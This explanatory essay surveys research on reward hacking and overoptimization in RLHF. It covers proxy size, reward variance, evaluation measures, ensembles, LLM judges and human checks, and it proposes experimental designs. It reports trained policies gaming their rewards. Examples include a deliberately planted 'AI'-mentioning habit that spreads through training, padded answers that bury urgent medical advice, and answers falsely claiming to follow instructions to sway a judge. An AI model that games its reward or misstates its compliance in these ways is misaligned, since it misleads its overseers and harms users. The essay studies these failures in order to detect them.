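Sriraman and Block study this situation, in which answers are selected using a learned reward and wins are determined using the true reward. They measure the proxy's quality by how often it disagrees with the true reward about two answers from the SFT policy, counting a tie under only one of the two rewards as half a disagreement. They prove that if disagreements are rare enough, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is still optimal for the true win rate. In the example, that N would be about 9.

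They also propose a variant of best-of-N that penalises unlikely answers, and prove that its performance does not decay as N grows. The guarantee still requires the proxy to be close to the true reward on ordinary pairs, which someone has to check using judgements that don't come from the proxy.

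## How does the size of the reward model change the results?

The WARP researchers gave up a stronger check on their results so that they could train on the largest reward model they had. That choice is easier to justify if large reward models are hard to hack. In oracle experiments, larger proxy reward models allow more optimisation before quality falls. But some large reward models are easier to hack than smaller ones, and training with a larger reward model doesn't always produce a better policy.

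### Larger proxies and the oracle's peak

Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the number of comparisons fixed and varied the proxy's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance. In best-of-N, both coefficients of the fitted curve changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. The coefficient $\beta$, which bends the curve back down, fell as the proxy grew, and larger proxies led to higher oracle scores overall.

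In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy and only $\beta$ changed. According to the formula, all the proxies then give the same oracle gain at a KL of 1 nat, where $\log d = 0$, and the advantage of a larger proxy appears only as the policy drifts further. The peak's height is $\beta$ times its position $d^*$, so when $\beta$ falls, the peak moves outwards much faster than it rises. The first row below is the earlier invented example, and the other two lower only $\beta$, with $\alpha = 0.6$ throughout:

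| $\beta$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Oracle gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.01 | 122 |
| 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

Reducing $\beta$ by a third raises the peak by less than a factor of two but moves it to more than seven times the KL. At a KL of 55 nats, the policy trained on the weakest of these proxies has lost all of its gain, while the policy trained on the strongest is at its peak.

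The policy's size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with their usual 1.2-billion-parameter one, optimising both against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher oracle score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL, and the proxy overestimated its gains by almost the same amount. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. Two policy sizes are limited evidence, but they suggest that a strong policy doesn't hack a given reward model sooner than a weak one.

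Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655.

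Gao and colleagues suspected, and found weak evidence, that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data. If this is true, size matters only because it makes the proxy more accurate. The relationship can't be exact, though, since some of Coste and colleagues' proxies had lower losses than others of the same size and still led to more reward hacking.

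### Comparison data and a 70-billion-parameter oracle

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a much larger oracle:

1. A 4-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen3 family wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt.
2. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 chose the better answer in each pair.
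3. Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.
4. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, best-of-N selected answers at many values of N, and Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average oracle score.

Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL of $K$ from its starting point can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if it knows every reward. The data set another limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. If a fraction $p$ of those are possible answers to a given prompt, the policy can do no better than choose the best of about $2pM$ answers. Together the two limits give

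$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this limit when $M$ and $K$ are large. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the limit stops rising at a KL of 8.7 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that point by only 0.69 nats.

If the KL is large enough, the peak gain should therefore grow very slowly, as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 to 3,000 comparisons adds as much as going from 3,000 to about 18,000, or from 18,000 to about 130,000.

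This law explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak scores of ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on different amounts of data. A law based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which law is better. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse, at 80.3% and 57.1%. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over all three alternatives, although the fit for the largest was slightly looser, at 97.2%. Random noise that changed about a third of the labels also loosened the fit.

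The same form of law held for all three proxy sizes. The theoretical limit applies however the comparisons are used, so it does not depend on the proxy's size. A larger proxy could get closer to the limit but not beyond it. However, the theory assumes that a comparison between two answers gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model generalises from the answers it has seen. Larger pretrained models probably generalise better, which the theory represents only roughly, through $p$. The statistical tests compare different laws at each proxy size and do not compare one size with another.

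The experiment has limited implications for a laboratory without an oracle, because the recorded peak is the score at the best N, and Aouad and colleagues needed the oracle to find that N. They also didn't train any policies, but used best-of-N and a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates the exact solution of the RLHF objective. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the slow growth may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

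### Large reward models that are easy to fool

In these experiments, proxies of different sizes came from one model family and learned from the same comparisons. Publicly released reward models differ in many other ways, and among them size is a much poorer guide. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight on pairs containing a good answer and a "hacked" one. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers drafted or revised the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one to add a single fault, such as an invented authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping its length and structure. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark. The results on 967 test pairs were:

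| Reward model | Parameters | Share of pairs in which it preferred the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
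| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The 20-billion-parameter model came third, behind Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It did better than each of them on six of the 13 types of attack, worse on five and the same on two, although Liu and colleagues write that it did worse than both on most types. Its average is lower mainly because of pairs in which the bad answer responds to a different but related question. It preferred the good answer in 67% of those pairs, compared with 81% for the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model and 92% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

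The two InternLM2 models allow a fairer comparison because they belong to the same family. The larger one scored ten points higher overall and did better on ten of the 13 types of attack. But it did worse on two of the three types that rely on fake or unsupported authority, and on one of them it scored 79%, compared with 96% for the smaller model. So size probably helps on average, but it can make particular weaknesses worse. The two 8-billion-parameter models, both built on versions of Llama 3, differed by 12 points, which is more than the gain from making InternLM2 eleven times as large.

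A small change to the reward model can also matter as much as its size. HARVE, the method the paper is named after, uses examples in which the reward model scored the hacked answer higher to find the directions in the model's internal representation that separate hacked answers from good ones. It then makes the final layer less sensitive to those directions, with no further training. After this edit, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in about 80% of the test pairs, as often as the unedited 20-billion-parameter model. The edit used examples of some of the attack types in the test, so it may help less against new ones.

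Liu and colleagues tested the reward models only on existing answers and didn't train policies against the models. A policy might find different faults from those that GPT-5-mini introduced.

### Does a larger reward model train a better policy?

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, separated the effect of size from that of data. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, both starting from the open TÜLU 2 models. One of each size learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by a language model, and one of each from a larger mixture that included UltraFeedback. They used each reward model for best-of-16 sampling and for training a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO:

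| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-16 | School maths after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate after PPO | Average of all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

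The SFT policy averaged 56.8 on the full set of tests. PPO with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model added 5.4 points, and replacing that reward model with one more than five times as large added only another 0.6. Most of this further gain came from school maths. The reward model with the best score on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, produced the policy with the lowest average.

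The larger reward models helped much more in best-of-16 than in PPO, and the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model nearly doubled the best-of-16 gain. Best-of-16 keeps answers close to those of the SFT policy, at a KL of about 1.8 nats, so differences in reward model accuracy on ordinary answers may affect the results more directly. PPO can move the policy to answers that neither reward model scores accurately.

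A larger reward model did have other advantages. Ivison and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model worked well with a weaker KL penalty than the 13-billion-parameter version did. When they trained on prompts from the school-maths dataset, both large reward models raised the policy's score substantially, at best from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model did worse with these unfamiliar prompts than with UltraFeedback's own.

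A larger reward model can also use its extra capacity to learn noise. The mixture raised the smaller model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points but the larger model's by only 0.3. Ivison and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger model fitted noisy comparisons from an online question-and-answer site more closely.

One of their other runs shows that a large reward model doesn't guarantee an improvement. They used the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model to train a policy based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The policy's average score rose from 61.3 to 65.8 when they trained it on UltraFeedback prompts. When they added maths and coding prompts, the average fell to 58.9, below its starting point, and the reasoning score dropped from 58.6 to 40.6. Possible causes include an unstable training run and reward hacking on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training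 data. Recording an oracle score throughout the run could have helped to show which was more likely.

### Accuracy and reward variance

A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy, partly because training depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time, and a reward model scores them $r_1$ and $r_2$. As training increases the log-odds of the first answer, the expected reward rises at a rate of $0.25\,(r_1 - r_2)$. If one reward model scores the answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 0.1 and 0, both rank the pair correctly, but the second gives a training signal a tenth as strong.

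Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both true quality and the proxy score, however accurate the reward model is. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

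To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the oracle. They varied the share of the comparisons that came from the policy's own answers. They also altered the oracle itself to make a reward model that ranked every answer correctly but gave likely answers very similar scores. All the reward models were on a common scale:

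| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Oracle with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the oracle score much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies worked better than training directly on the oracle. After one epoch, the gain in oracle score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model, and Razin and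 colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the oracle score levelled off sooner with a proxy than with the oracle, and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given oracle score at a lower KL.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, again using ArmoRM to measure quality. The reward model that led to the highest ArmoRM score varied by policy. The largest of the four scored 74.5 on RewardBench, lower than a 3-billion-parameter model (90.9) and a 2-billion-parameter model (88.4).

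RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four reward models on RewardBench but had the highest reward variance for every policy. It also produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, this increase didn't lead to a higher ArmoRM score. Someone comparing the four by proxy reward alone would have chosen the least accurate one.

### Which tests of accuracy predict overoptimization?

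RewardBench's weak link to policy quality may be partly a fault of the test. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models on maths problems, where they could use the correctness of the final answer as the measure of quality. For each reward model, they ran best-of-N up to N = 1,024 on 500 problems and fitted one curve to the proxy reward and another to true quality. Their measure of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the quality curve:

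$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ is true quality, $g$ is the proxy reward, $x$ is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $k$ is the end of the tested range. In the earlier invented example, where the true gain is $d(1-0.25d)$ and the proxy gain is $1.2d$, $\gamma$ is 0.8 if the test stops at the peak of the true gain. Quality hasn't fallen by that point, so $\gamma$ measures how far the proxy overstates the improvement, not reward hacking itself.

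This measure, $\gamma$, predicted the results of PPO fairly well, explaining more than 70% of the variation between reward models. Computing it takes over 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicted $\gamma$ but needed less computation. RewardBench's maths section pairs a human-written solution with a wrong answer from GPT-4, and accuracy on pairs like these explained only 1–3% of the variation in $\gamma$. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and step-by-step machine solutions averaged 407, so a reward model can separate many of the pairs by style or length without checking the maths.

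The most predictive test used three correct and three incorrect answers per problem, written by various models. The reward model succeeded on a problem only if it scored every correct answer higher than every incorrect one. This test explained 94% of the variation for one policy and 84% for the other. But the tests that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the ones that best predicted PPO results, so Kim and colleagues recommend using $\gamma$ as a guide, not as the target.

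These results make it harder to infer the safety of WARP's reward model from its size, or even from a high accuracy score. The result of a more demanding accuracy test would be better evidence, although Kim and colleagues lacked the resources to try larger reward models.

### How size can mislead

A larger proxy may only postpone the decline until after the run ends. Suppose researchers train policies with $\alpha = 0.6$ and stop at a KL of 30 nats. With the smaller proxy ($\beta = 0.3$), the oracle gain has by then fallen from a peak of 0.82 to 0.49. With the larger one ($\beta = 0.2$), it is 1.42 and still rising, and it would not start to fall until 55 nats, so the run would not show the decline. Low reward variance could have a similar effect by slowing training so much that the policy doesn't move far enough to hack the reward model.

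To test whether a larger proxy prevents the oracle score from falling or only postpones the fall, researchers could train policies on proxies of several sizes. They would continue each run until the oracle score clearly fell, or until the KL was far beyond anything developers would use, and then compare the heights and positions of the peaks rather than the scores at a fixed number of steps. Postponement would still be useful if the peak lay beyond the KL of any practical run, but a laboratory could rely on that only if it knew where the peak was.

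A proxy close in size to the oracle may also look safe because it can imitate the oracle, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had half as many parameters as their oracle and the same architecture. Here is an invented example of what could happen:

| Proxy | Gain according to the proxy | Gain according to the oracle | Gain according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
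| Large | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

With the large proxy, the gap between proxy and oracle scores shrinks from 2.0 to 0.2, so overoptimization seems almost to have disappeared. But readers still find less than half of the predicted gain. The larger proxy is better mostly at predicting the oracle, and only slightly better at predicting people's judgments.

An experiment could test for this by using two oracles from different model families and training small and large proxies from both families on each oracle's labels. If large proxies have an advantage only when they share the oracle's family, imitation explains much of that advantage. People would also need to compare the final policies, since both oracles could make the same mistakes. Aouad and colleagues' design is less exposed to the imitation problem because their oracle came from a different family and was more than 17 times as large as their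 largest proxy.

Larger reward models usually differ from smaller ones in their pretraining and comparison data as well as their size. The HARVE test of eight models can't show how much each of these factors contributes to a difference in results. Ivison and colleagues' four reward models separate size from comparison data, but all four come from one model family, and the benchmarks measure only how the finished policies performed.

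A fuller experiment would take two or more model families, each with several sizes pretrained on the same text, and train every model on each of several comparison datasets. Researchers would repeat each combination with different random seeds to see how much of the variation is chance. They could then measure the effect of size by comparing models within a family, and the effect of pretraining by comparing families at the same size. They would also optimise the same policy against every reward model and track its quality with the same independent judge. A first version could use best-of-N, which takes less compute, but this would leave out the effect of reward variance, so at least some of the combinations would need full reinforcement learning.

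## What can stand in for an oracle?

A lab that trains on its best reward model can still check the policy with a second reward model, a language-model judge, human raters, benchmarks or tasks with checkable answers. Each check is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the training reward model's errors on the answers that training has pushed the policy towards. A check that is highly accurate on ordinary answers can still share the reward model's errors on those answers.

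Suppose the proxy's score is an answer's quality $X$ plus an error $e_p$, and a checker's score is $X + e_c$. All three are normally distributed, and both errors are independent of quality. When selection raises the average proxy score by one point, the checker's average rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_p, e_c)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(e_p)}$$

If quality, the proxy's error and the checker's error have equal variance, the proxy and the checker each put 75% of random pairs in the right order, and quality rises by 0.5 points for every point of proxy score. The checker's score also rises by 0.5 points if its errors are independent of the proxy's. It rises by 0.75 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 1 point if they are identical. All of these checkers would have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, so a team can't use that accuracy to determine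 which one it has.

### A second reward model

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, producing 25 reward models per size. These models were nearly interchangeable on ordinary summaries of Reddit posts. Those of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

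They diverged once one of them chose the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and then scored its picks with the others. The average gains over a single random summary were:

| Parameters | Gain according to the model that chose | According to models from the same pretrained copy | According to models from other pretrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
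| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Reward models from the same pretrained copy showed 89–94% of the gain, while those from other copies showed 74–80%. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore overrate some of the same summaries, so checking with a model that differs only in its fine-tuning seed will miss some of this overrating. Even 74–80% probably overstates how much of the gain is real, because all 25 models were trained on the same comparisons.

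Averaging several reward models to form the proxy also worked better when their pretraining differed. In dialogue, a larger T5 reward model scored policies trained with the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty tried at that size. The policy trained on a single reward model scored −0.35 on average. The policy trained on the average of five reward models from one pretrained copy scored 0.04, and the one trained on the average of five with different pretraining scored 1.22.

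That larger T5 model was more accurate than any of the proxies, but it was trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, and gave it written instructions for comparing answers. This evaluation showed more reward hacking than the T5 model's did, with win rates that fell as the KL grew. They concluded that an evaluator trained on the proxy's comparisons can overestimate a policy's quality, so holding back a larger reward model for evaluation may not be enough.

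Every reward model in an ensemble shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness came to write about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the comparison data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same way on answers far from their training data.

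In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) constructed a case where agreement between reward models was especially misleading. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter policy so that, on prompts containing "can you", about half its answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. They trained reward models on GPT-4.1's rankings of the answers. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 20% to 60%, and PPO raised it to almost 100%.

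Hahm and colleagues tested eight reward models in two ways. They first used matched pairs, in which the two answers were similar except that one kept mentioning "AI". They then scored the policy's own answers. Scores are comparable only within a row:

| Reward model | Learned from this policy's answers? | Matched pairs in which it preferred "AI" | Average score, policy's answers with "AI" | Average score, policy's answers without "AI" |
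|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 76.9% | 6.57 | −1.91 |
| InfoRM | Yes | 87.0% | 4.59 | −0.65 |
| WARM | Yes | 96.8% | 3.41 | −1.33 |
| RRM | Yes | 62.6% | 1.33 | −3.75 |
| Skywork-Reward | No | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | No | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | No | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | No | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

InfoRM, WARM and RRM are designs meant to resist reward hacking, and the last four are public models trained elsewhere. All eight gave the policy's "AI" answers higher scores. The four public models' higher scores were justified, because those answers were better in other respects. But their agreement didn't show whether training was also spreading an unwanted habit. The matched pairs showed which reward models had learned to reward the word itself, though a team can build such pairs only for a habit it already suspects. The policy was also built to have this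 flaw, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces it.

### Language-model judges

A general language model that follows written instructions hasn't learned from the proxy's comparisons, which removes one source of shared error. It agrees with people moderately often. In a survey by Hahm and colleagues, people chose the best and worst of four answers to each prompt. GPT-4.1 picked the same best answer 54% of the time, where chance would give 25%, and ranked people's best answer above their worst 75% of the time.

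Newer models may do somewhat better. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 reached 0.48 against the majority human vote and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, compared with 0.72 between human experts. The task was judging suggested improvements to user interfaces, so the figures may not apply to chat.

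Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge stays accurate as a policy is trained. They replaced the proxy reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same policies, but their scores were not used in training. Each agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

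On ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training judges, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, and the stronger judge agreed on 92%. But during training with the weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The panel may therefore share some of them, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge.

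Showing or withholding the rubric had an even larger effect than changing the judge. The panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, and the rubrics rewarded completeness far more than they penalised those faults. A checker that uses the proxy's criteria repeats any mistake in them, however good a judge it is. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which two judges from different model families rate answers without seeing the training rubric.

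Even two outside judges can reach opposite conclusions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), another study of rubric training, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna to compare trained policies with the untrained model. In medicine, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT in 94%. In science, DeepSeek preferred it in 1% of pairs and GPT in 90%, so either judge alone would have suggested a clear result. Another judge, from the same family as the training judge, found a smaller loss of quality in the medical policy than DeepSeek did.

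Judges have known biases towards style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five language-model judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. These biases vary, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a single figure for agreement with people can hide them. Repeating the same judgement doesn't help either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

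Model judges cost less than human raters, but the cost isn't negligible. Mahmoud and colleagues had three judges grade 300 prompts every 25 training steps, which takes at least 16,200 calls to frontier models over 450 steps. Their cheaper alternative uses only the policy. They showed it the rubric, sampled ten answers per prompt, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to give those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Its size tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. But because it tracks a rubric score, it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

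### Human raters

Human judgments are the closest available measure of true quality, though they may share some of the reward model's biases, particularly if the same labellers produced its training comparisons.

Hahm and colleagues' survey shows both the cost and the limits of human ratings. Twenty crowd workers each read four answers to each of 50 prompts. In 36% of the usable cases, they chose an answer containing "AI" as the best and one without it as the worst, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. The raters were right that those answers were better, but their votes didn't record why. Human ratings of overall quality would have shown an improvement without revealing the accompanying habit of using "AI".

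Individual judgements are also noisy. The two annotators in *Judging the Judges* agreed on only 53% of the formatting pairs, barely more than chance, though those pairs were deliberately close. Averaging reduces this noise, but it may take an expert to spot some errors, such as a false medical claim.

### Benchmarks and checkable tasks

A benchmark with an answer key costs little to run and doesn't reward style, but it measures only a narrow part of what a policy does. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training reduced a 4-billion-parameter medical policy's score on MedQA, a set of exam questions, from 65.2 to 62.6. Its score on HealthBench, where a judge checks answers against criteria written for each question, rose from 26.1 to 31.9. Someone who saw only these two results might reasonably have called the training a success.

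The researchers had also held back a set of physician-written HealthBench criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. The policy's score on these fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. A language model applied the criteria, so the exact scores depend on that judge, but a multiple-choice exam can't measure this fault.

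A program can check whether a response follows some instructions, such as a word limit. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions of this kind. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a policy trained on one rubric reward model gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of chat prompts on which a language model compares answers. Adjusting for style reduced the gain to 2.5 points. The share of IFEval prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, a drop of about three standard errors.

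After training, 56 of the policy's 541 answers included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one for the untrained model. Such a claim can influence a judge that only reads the answer, but it can't affect a program that counts words, so the program's errors are almost completely independent of the proxy's. However, a policy can meet a word limit with a useless answer, so checkable tasks reveal little about tone, relevance or judgement.

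### Designs for a team with one best reward model

The simplest design is to train on the second-largest reward model and hold back the largest, much as WARM did with its control. The team can later use the method that did best to train its released policy on the largest model. The stopping point won't transfer exactly, but larger proxies tend to peak at a higher KL, so a limit found with the smaller proxy is likely to be cautious.

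A team that can't set aside its largest reward model as an oracle could run an oracle experiment at small scale, as Coste and colleagues did with public models, but it would be hard to know which results carry over. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles beat single reward models and prevented reward hacking, with the help of a small KL penalty in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons and larger reward models, also found that ensembles beat single reward models, but not that they prevented reward hacking. The ranking of the two methods held up better than the claim that ensembles prevent reward hacking.

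To test a ranking of methods, the team can repeat the small experiment at two or three sizes and see whether the order stays the same. Two methods would come out in the same order at two sizes half the time by chance, but four methods would do so only once in 24. If the order changes between a 44-million-parameter proxy and a 1.3-billion-parameter one, the team has little reason to trust the ranking for a proxy twenty times larger.

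Another design splits the preference data so that the proxy and the checker share no comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier example in which Bai and colleagues trained a policy on one reward model and measured it with another. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two reward models started from language models pretrained on the same data, so the gap probably understated the overoptimization. Splitting also leaves each reward model with less training data, and it doesn't remove biases that all the labellers share.

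People can also rate a few checkpoints across the KL range, which requires no second reward model. The standard error of a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 4.4 points either way. Suppose five checkpoints, in order of KL, beat the SFT policy in 58%, 66%, 70%, 67% and 61% of 500 comparisons each. The drop from 70% to 61% is about three standard errors, so the last checkpoint is very probably worse than the third. The drop from 70% to 67% is only about one standard error. These 2,500 comparisons would show that quality fell, but they wouldn't locate the peak precisely.

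### A worked example

An invented team wants to know whether merging policies gives better answers than ordinary reinforcement learning at the same KL. It has 100,000 human comparisons and two pretrained language models from different families, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. It combines several of the designs above:

1. The team splits the comparisons so that no prompt or labeller appears in more than one part. It uses 45,000 for the proxy, 45,000 for the control and 10,000 to test both.
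2. The 9-billion-parameter model becomes the proxy and the 27-billion-parameter model becomes the control.
3. The team trains policies with each method three times, using different random seeds, and saves checkpoints at KLs of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 nats.
4. Both reward models score every checkpoint's answers to 2,000 new prompts, which makes 60,000 answers in all.
5. People compare the checkpoints on which the two reward models disagree.

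The team rescales the scores so that the SFT policy's answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The average gains might look like this:

| KL (nats) | Proxy, ordinary | Proxy, merged | Control, ordinary | Control, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

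Merging improves the front everywhere when scored by the proxy, but when scored by the control it makes no difference up to 10 nats and makes the front worse from 20 nats onwards. With 6,000 answers per method at each KL, the sampling error on a difference between methods is about 0.02. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of it.

The control could be the one that is wrong, so the team has to ask people to compare the two methods directly at 40 nats, and to compare each method's 20-nat checkpoint with its 80-nat checkpoint. With 800 comparisons for each of these three questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the team has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%. The 2,400 comparisons take 120 hours at three minutes per comparison.

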